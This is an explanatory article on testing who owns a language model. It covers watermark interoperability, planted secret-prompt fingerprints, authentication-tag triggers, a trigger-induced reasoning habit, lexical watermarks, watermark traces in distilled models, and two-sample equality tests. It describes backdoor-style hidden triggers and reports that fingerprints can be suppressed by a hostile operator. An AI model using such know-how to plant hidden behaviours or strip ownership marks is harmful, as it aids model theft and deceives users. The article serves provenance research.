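Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by the next deadline, February 2, 2027. According to Freshfields, they can share a standard interface that passes a text to the right detector, run a common detector as a consortium, or embed a public signpost in the content that names the detector to use. They may also choose another equally effective solution.

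For plain text, the choice affects the error rate. A system that sends each text to 20 companies' detectors has the same problem as the lecturer who tests 20 paragraphs. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each detector's rate would have to be 0.05%. On the bell curves used above, a detector that catches 80% of marked 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate would catch about 45% at 0.05%. A signpost avoids most of this loss because the tester needs to run only the detector it names.

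## How ownership of a text-generating model can still be tested

The match test fails when a prompt has many valid answers, but a developer who suspects a rival of copying its model has other tests. Which one to use depends on what the rival may have done. If the rival is running a stolen or leaked file, as in the Mistral case, it has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and any mark the developer planted in them. If it trained its own model on answers from the developer's model, it received only text, so the mark has to be in the text. A reseller may instead advertise a well-known model but run a cheaper one, and customers can check for this by comparing answers.

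The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT would not expose a stolen model file, because the program that samples the tokens applies the watermark key, and a thief can run the file with an ordinary sampler.

If the rival publishes its weights, the developer can compare them directly with its own. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the average distance between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of 14 other models. Three unrelated models were 115 to 145 units away. Of eleven models fine-tuned from Llama 2, ten were less than 94 units away, but one was 189 units away. The researchers conclude that such comparisons cannot verify ownership. That seems too pessimistic, since a threshold of 100 would have identified ten of the eleven fine-tuned models without flagging an unrelated one. However, three unrelated models are far too few to establish a false positive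 rate, and most commercial services don't publish their weights.

### A fixed reply to a secret prompt

Instructional Fingerprinting restores a single valid answer by training the model to reply to ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Each prompt contains a random jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, which ordinary users are unlikely to type. The 60 training examples are the ten secret prompts and 50 ordinary ones that keep the model from writing nonsense elsewhere. Marking the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took less than a minute on one chip. To test a suspect model, the owner sends the ten prompts and counts how often the model gives that reply.

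The researchers report p-values for whether a marked model still gives the reply more than 75% of the time after fine-tuning, but they do not calculate how often an unmarked model would pass. An unmarked model is very unlikely to answer a jumble of characters with "hedgehog". But ten matches are not ten independent pieces of evidence when all the prompts have the same answer, as with the image classifier whose triggers were all labeled "airplane".

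Random replies solve this problem. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) includes a test with 1,024 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the owner draws the third token of the planted reply from three candidates and lets the model complete the reply with its most likely tokens. The owner then trains the model to give exactly these replies. An independent model has no information about the draw, so if the three candidates are equally likely, it matches at most a third of the time. The test reports a copy if the number of matches m satisfies

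m ≥ n/3 + √(n ln(1/α)/2)

where n is the number of prompts and α is the permitted false positive rate. With 1,024 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, the owner needs 401 matches, or 39%. The formula is a general bound for independent outcomes and is slightly stricter than the binomial tail, which would require about 389. An unrelated model should score far below one third, because the rest of its reply has to match too.

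### A trigger with a secret tag

In *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) put the mark in the company's service without changing the model's weights. A small program checks every query for a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. If the tag is correct, the program adds proof of ownership to the answer. Otherwise the customer gets the model's ordinary answer.

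The longer the tag, the less likely someone is to set off the mark by accident. A random 128-bit tag would be correct about once in 3 × 10^38 tries. In practice, ordinary customers therefore never see the mark, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it does not affect the quality of their answers.

The scheme can expose an app developer who buys access to the model and presents it as their own. An app that claims to use the model but returns no proof may be running a cheaper one. But an app that rewrites its users' queries before passing them on could spoil the tag. The scheme also cannot detect a model trained on the service's ordinary answers, or a stolen model file, because the thief would not need the program that checks for tags.

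Zhao and colleagues considered digital signatures, which are slower to compute than tags. Tags have a disadvantage in a dispute, since anyone who can check a tag can also create one. A judge who wanted to check the tags independently would need the company's secret key.

### A planted habit of reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoT*, plant a pattern that the model can express in many ways. When a maths problem contains the trigger "thgirypoc" ("copyright" backwards), the model adds unnecessary checks to its reasoning before answering. They train this habit by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and a scoring rule rewards it for a correct result, for extra checks when the trigger is present and for keeping those checks in the reasoning section.

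The pattern appeared in 99.81% to 100% of answers to problems that contained the trigger, across two models and two sets of problems. It never appeared without the trigger, which Zhang and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 0%.

That 0% covers only problems without the trigger, so it is not the chance of falsely accusing another developer. Zhang and colleagues also ran unmarked models, but they report only those models' accuracy, not how often the models show the pattern. The verification procedure sends the suspect model instructions meant to bring out the extra checks, and an unmarked model might follow them too. To find out how often that happens, the owner would have to send the same instructions and trigger to many independent models. The tester also needs a service that accepts such instructions and shows the model's reasoning.

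### What fine-tuning does to the mark

Fine-tuning can erase a planted reply, depending on how the owner trained the model to give it. In the first version of Instructional Fingerprinting that works through a service, ten of the eleven models gave the planted reply to only 32% to 44% of the secret prompts after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers then wrote the prompts as a dialogue and trained the model only on the reply, not on the random characters. After this change, the fine-tuned models gave the planted reply to every secret prompt in 11 of 12 tests and to 75% of them in the other. At a temperature of 0.7, the average rates ranged from 87.5% to 100%.

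Another version survived completely in all eleven models, but the owner needs part of the suspect model's weights to run the test. The test would have worked for the leaked Mistral file, but not for a rival that offers only a chat service.

Fine-tuning can also make the mark less specific, which makes it easier for someone else to discover. After training on the Dolly dataset, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the planted reply to 35.7% of prompts that resembled the secret ones, but never to normal prompts.

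R-CoT's pattern also survived fine-tuning on maths problems, appearing in at least 95.7% of triggered answers from the Llama model and 98.0% from the Qwen model. But the largest amount of fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's accuracy on triggered problems from 83.8% to 64.4%, so a thief would have little reason to train it that way. The owner had also used maths problems to plant the pattern, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern would survive training on other subjects.

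These experiments involve people who fine-tune a model for their own purposes without trying to remove a mark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that a hostile operator could suppress the Instructional Fingerprinting replies completely while losing less than 5% of the model's usefulness. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence that the operator's model was not derived from the owner's.

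A mark in the weights can work without a secret prompt. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a small random number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers serve as the key. An owner who has the suspect model's weights can check whether the changes to the scores correlate with the key. If only text is available, the owner adds up the key's numbers for every distinct token in it. The watermark resembles a fixed green list whose words have different strengths, and about 300 tokens are enough to detect it.

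Christ and colleagues tried to remove the mark by adding noise to the weights. The detection rate fell to 50% only when the quality score had dropped to 0 out of 100. They also prove that an attacker who doesn't know the original scores must make a much larger change to remove the mark than was needed to add it. For detection from text, however, the proof covers only attackers who change those same scores, and ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model.

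### Synonyms in a text service

He and colleagues' lexical watermark swaps synonyms and spellings in a service's answers. It could identify a copied translation model even when only 10% of the model's training translations came from the marked service. It also worked when the copier sent legal texts to a service trained on other material, with the copy still using the planted word 90% of the time.

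The substitutions can be clumsy. In one summary, a model trained on the marked answers wrote "a outstanding deal", where a model trained on unmarked answers wrote "a great deal".

The p-value for the translation model fell from below 10^−4 with one substitute per word to below 10^−18 with five, largely because the assumed chance rate drops from one half to one sixth. These rates assume that all synonyms are used equally often, but people and models favor some over others. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that lexical marks gave p-values that were too low even for models that had never seen marked text, so an owner who relied on them could accuse an innocent service.

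Swapping words also changes how often some common words appear. To hide this change, *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes each word choice depend on grammar. The program might write "area" after a pronoun and "region" after an article such as "the". An optimisation procedure chooses the rules so that each word's overall frequency hardly changes. With 36 grammatical categories, a rule based on three neighbouring words has 46,656 possible combinations, too many for a copier to check with a limited number of answers.

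CATER hides its mark better, but it provides weaker evidence of copying. On translation, its p-value was below 10^−7, compared with below 10^−10 for marks that use plain synonyms and below 10^−13 for marks that use spellings. CATER also works only if more than half of the copied model's training data carries the mark, because training on unmarked text soon restores the usual word choices.

He et al. warn that an owner could use CATER to sue innocent competitors, and suggest that judges require a p-value below 10^−6. CATER would often have difficulty meeting that standard. When they tested three designs of copying model on translation and summarisation, with a larger model as the original, they reported p-values only as below 10^−3, 10^−4 or 10^−5.

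### Traces of a watermark in a copy

A text watermark can serve the same purpose without fixed synonyms. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the key's bias toward certain tokens, an effect Sander and colleagues call radioactivity. The ordinary detector may be enough to find this bias. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on green-list text with a z-score of about 20 produced text that scored about 6, above the paper's threshold of 4.

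But the trace is often too weak for that. The green list after one seeding window is unrelated to the list after another, so the copy learns a preference only at windows that occurred in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore test the suspect at those windows. If they have its weights, they go through these steps:

1. The owner collects marked text from its own model, on subjects that the suspect may have trained on.
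2. The owner feeds this text to the suspect. At each position, it records which token the suspect considers most likely to come next, but continues with the original text.
3. It checks whether the predicted token is green, using the preceding tokens of the original text as the seeding window.
4. It skips a position if the same window occurred earlier in the text. The suspect could otherwise get a high score by copying a green token it has just read.
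5. It counts each combination of window and predicted token only once.
6. It computes the p-value from the binomial tail, as for a single text.

An owner who can only query the suspect model sends it questions and scores the answers. The owner scores only windows that occur in the owner's marked text and did not appear in the question. In the main experiment, about 1.5 million tokens of answers left 600,000 to score. Collecting 1.5 million tokens takes about 15,000 queries at 100 tokens per answer.

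The rule about windows in the input is essential. The p-values of unmarked models should average 0.5. Without the rule, they averaged 0.053 for tests that use the weights and below 10^−30 for tests that use queries, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence against an innocent developer. With the rule, the averages were 0.46 and 0.42.

Scoring so many tokens can reveal a tiny preference for green tokens. With γ = 0.25, a 200-token text needs about 39% green tokens for a p-value of 1 in 100,000, but 25.4% is enough with 225,000 tokens.

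Sander and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 write 100,000 questions and answers, marked with a green list and a two-token window. They then trained Llama 1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. The results depended on whether the owner had kept the text it gave the suspect:

| What the owner has | Share of training data with the mark | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect's weights and a record of the text | 1% | below 10^−30 |
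| Queries and a record of the text | 1% | below 10^−10 |
| Suspect's weights, no record | 5% | below 10^−5 |
| Queries, no record | 10% | below 10^−5 |

A rival that uses several accounts or goes through an intermediary puts the owner in one of the last two rows.

The length of the seeding window matters even more than it does for editing. When all the training text carried a green-list mark and the tester scored 30,000 tokens through queries, the average p-value was about 10^−44 for a one-token window, 10^−10 for two tokens and 0.04 for four. Each longer window recurs less often, so the copy has too few examples of it to learn the preference. Google's published version of SynthID-Text uses four tokens, which suggests the trace would be hard to find without scoring far more text.

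Further training on human writing weakened the trace but did not remove it. In one case, the p-value rose from 10^−15 to 10^−8.

In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues applied the test to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. A 14-billion-parameter model, watermarked with a three-token seeding window, wrote out its reasoning on 5,000 maths problems. For each watermark, they kept about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions and trained a three-billion-parameter model on them. TextSeal, SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max all left a clear trace. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10^−84 with equal weights for all tokens and 3.7 × 10^−110 with more weight on higher-entropy tokens. With equal amounts of training data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

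Marking the solutions did not make them less useful to someone copying the model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the small model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.5% after training on unmarked solutions, and to between 75.2% and 79.9% after training on marked ones.

These conditions strongly favoured the tester, who had the small model's weights and the exact solutions used to train it, all of them marked. An owner who suspects a closed commercial model doesn't have its weights and doesn't know for certain what it was trained on. The experiment shows that the mark passes from one model to another, but a real case would produce much weaker evidence.

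A positive result is evidence that the suspect trained on marked text, but not that its developer collected the text deliberately. Sander and colleagues point out that people hired to write training examples may use ChatGPT to write them. Now that the largest services mark their output, a developer that gathers text from the web is also likely to collect some marked text by accident.

### Comparing two models' answers

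*Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether a service gives the same distribution of answers as a reference model. The tester draws many answers from each and runs a two-sample test, which checks whether the two groups differ more than chance would explain. This method doesn't need a planted mark.

A common statistic for such tests compares the similarity of answers within each group with the similarity between groups:

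D = s(A, A) + s(B, B) − 2 s(A, B)

Here s(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from group A and one from group B. Suppose each answer is a single word, and two answers have similarity 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The reference model outputs "grey" and "overcast" half the time each, while the suspect outputs "grey" 80% of the time and "overcast" 20%. Then D = 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the two distributions were the same, D would be 0, apart from chance variation.

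Scoring long answers this way would bring back the problem with the match test, because two long answers are almost never identical. The similarity measure therefore has to give partial credit, for example by using the share of positions where both answers have the same token.

To get a p-value, the tester pools both models' answers to each prompt, randomly splits them into two new groups and recomputes D. If 10 of 999 such shuffles give a D at least as high as the original, the p-value is 11/1,000, or about 1%. The tester doesn't need a formula for how either model generates text.

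The number of replies required depends on how much the models differ. If one model begins its reply with "grey" 50% of the time and the other 60%, a test of that word with a 5% false positive rate needs about 390 replies from each model to detect the difference 80% of the time. If the rates are 50% and 52%, it needs about 9,800 from each. A test that compares whole replies to many prompts can combine many small differences and may need fewer replies to each prompt.

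*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this test to three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered competition maths and science questions differently from the official models. The researchers tested eight model configurations on up to four sets of questions at a 5% significance level. If that meant 32 tests, one or two would be expected to show a difference even if every reseller were honest. The results broadly matched those of a second method, which identifies models by their answers, so chance is a less likely explanation.

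A two-sample test suits a customer who suspects a substitution better than an owner who suspects theft. The test assumes that the two models are the same and limits the chance of wrongly finding a difference. An owner wants to show that they are the same, but the test may fail to find a difference only because the sample was too small. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the official model, because the test covers only the answers compared.

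Even if the two distributions were identical, that would not settle who owns the model, since the service might have a licence. A thief can also change the distribution by fine-tuning the stolen model or lowering its temperature. The test would then correctly detect a difference, and the thief could present the result as evidence of independent work.

| Test | Unit of evidence | Access needed | Source of the chance rate |
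|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | One reply to a secret prompt | Queries, or weights for some versions | The owner's random choice of replies |
| Secret tag | One reply to a tagged query | Queries | The length of the tag |
| Reasoning pattern | One answer with visible reasoning | Queries with special instructions | How often unmarked models show the pattern, not reported for R-CoT |
| Lexical mark | One choice between synonyms or spellings | Queries | An assumption about how often each word occurs |
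| Trace of marked training text | One predicted token after a distinct window | Queries or weights, plus the key | The key |
| Two-sample test | One answer in a sample from each model | Queries to both models | Random shuffles of the answers |
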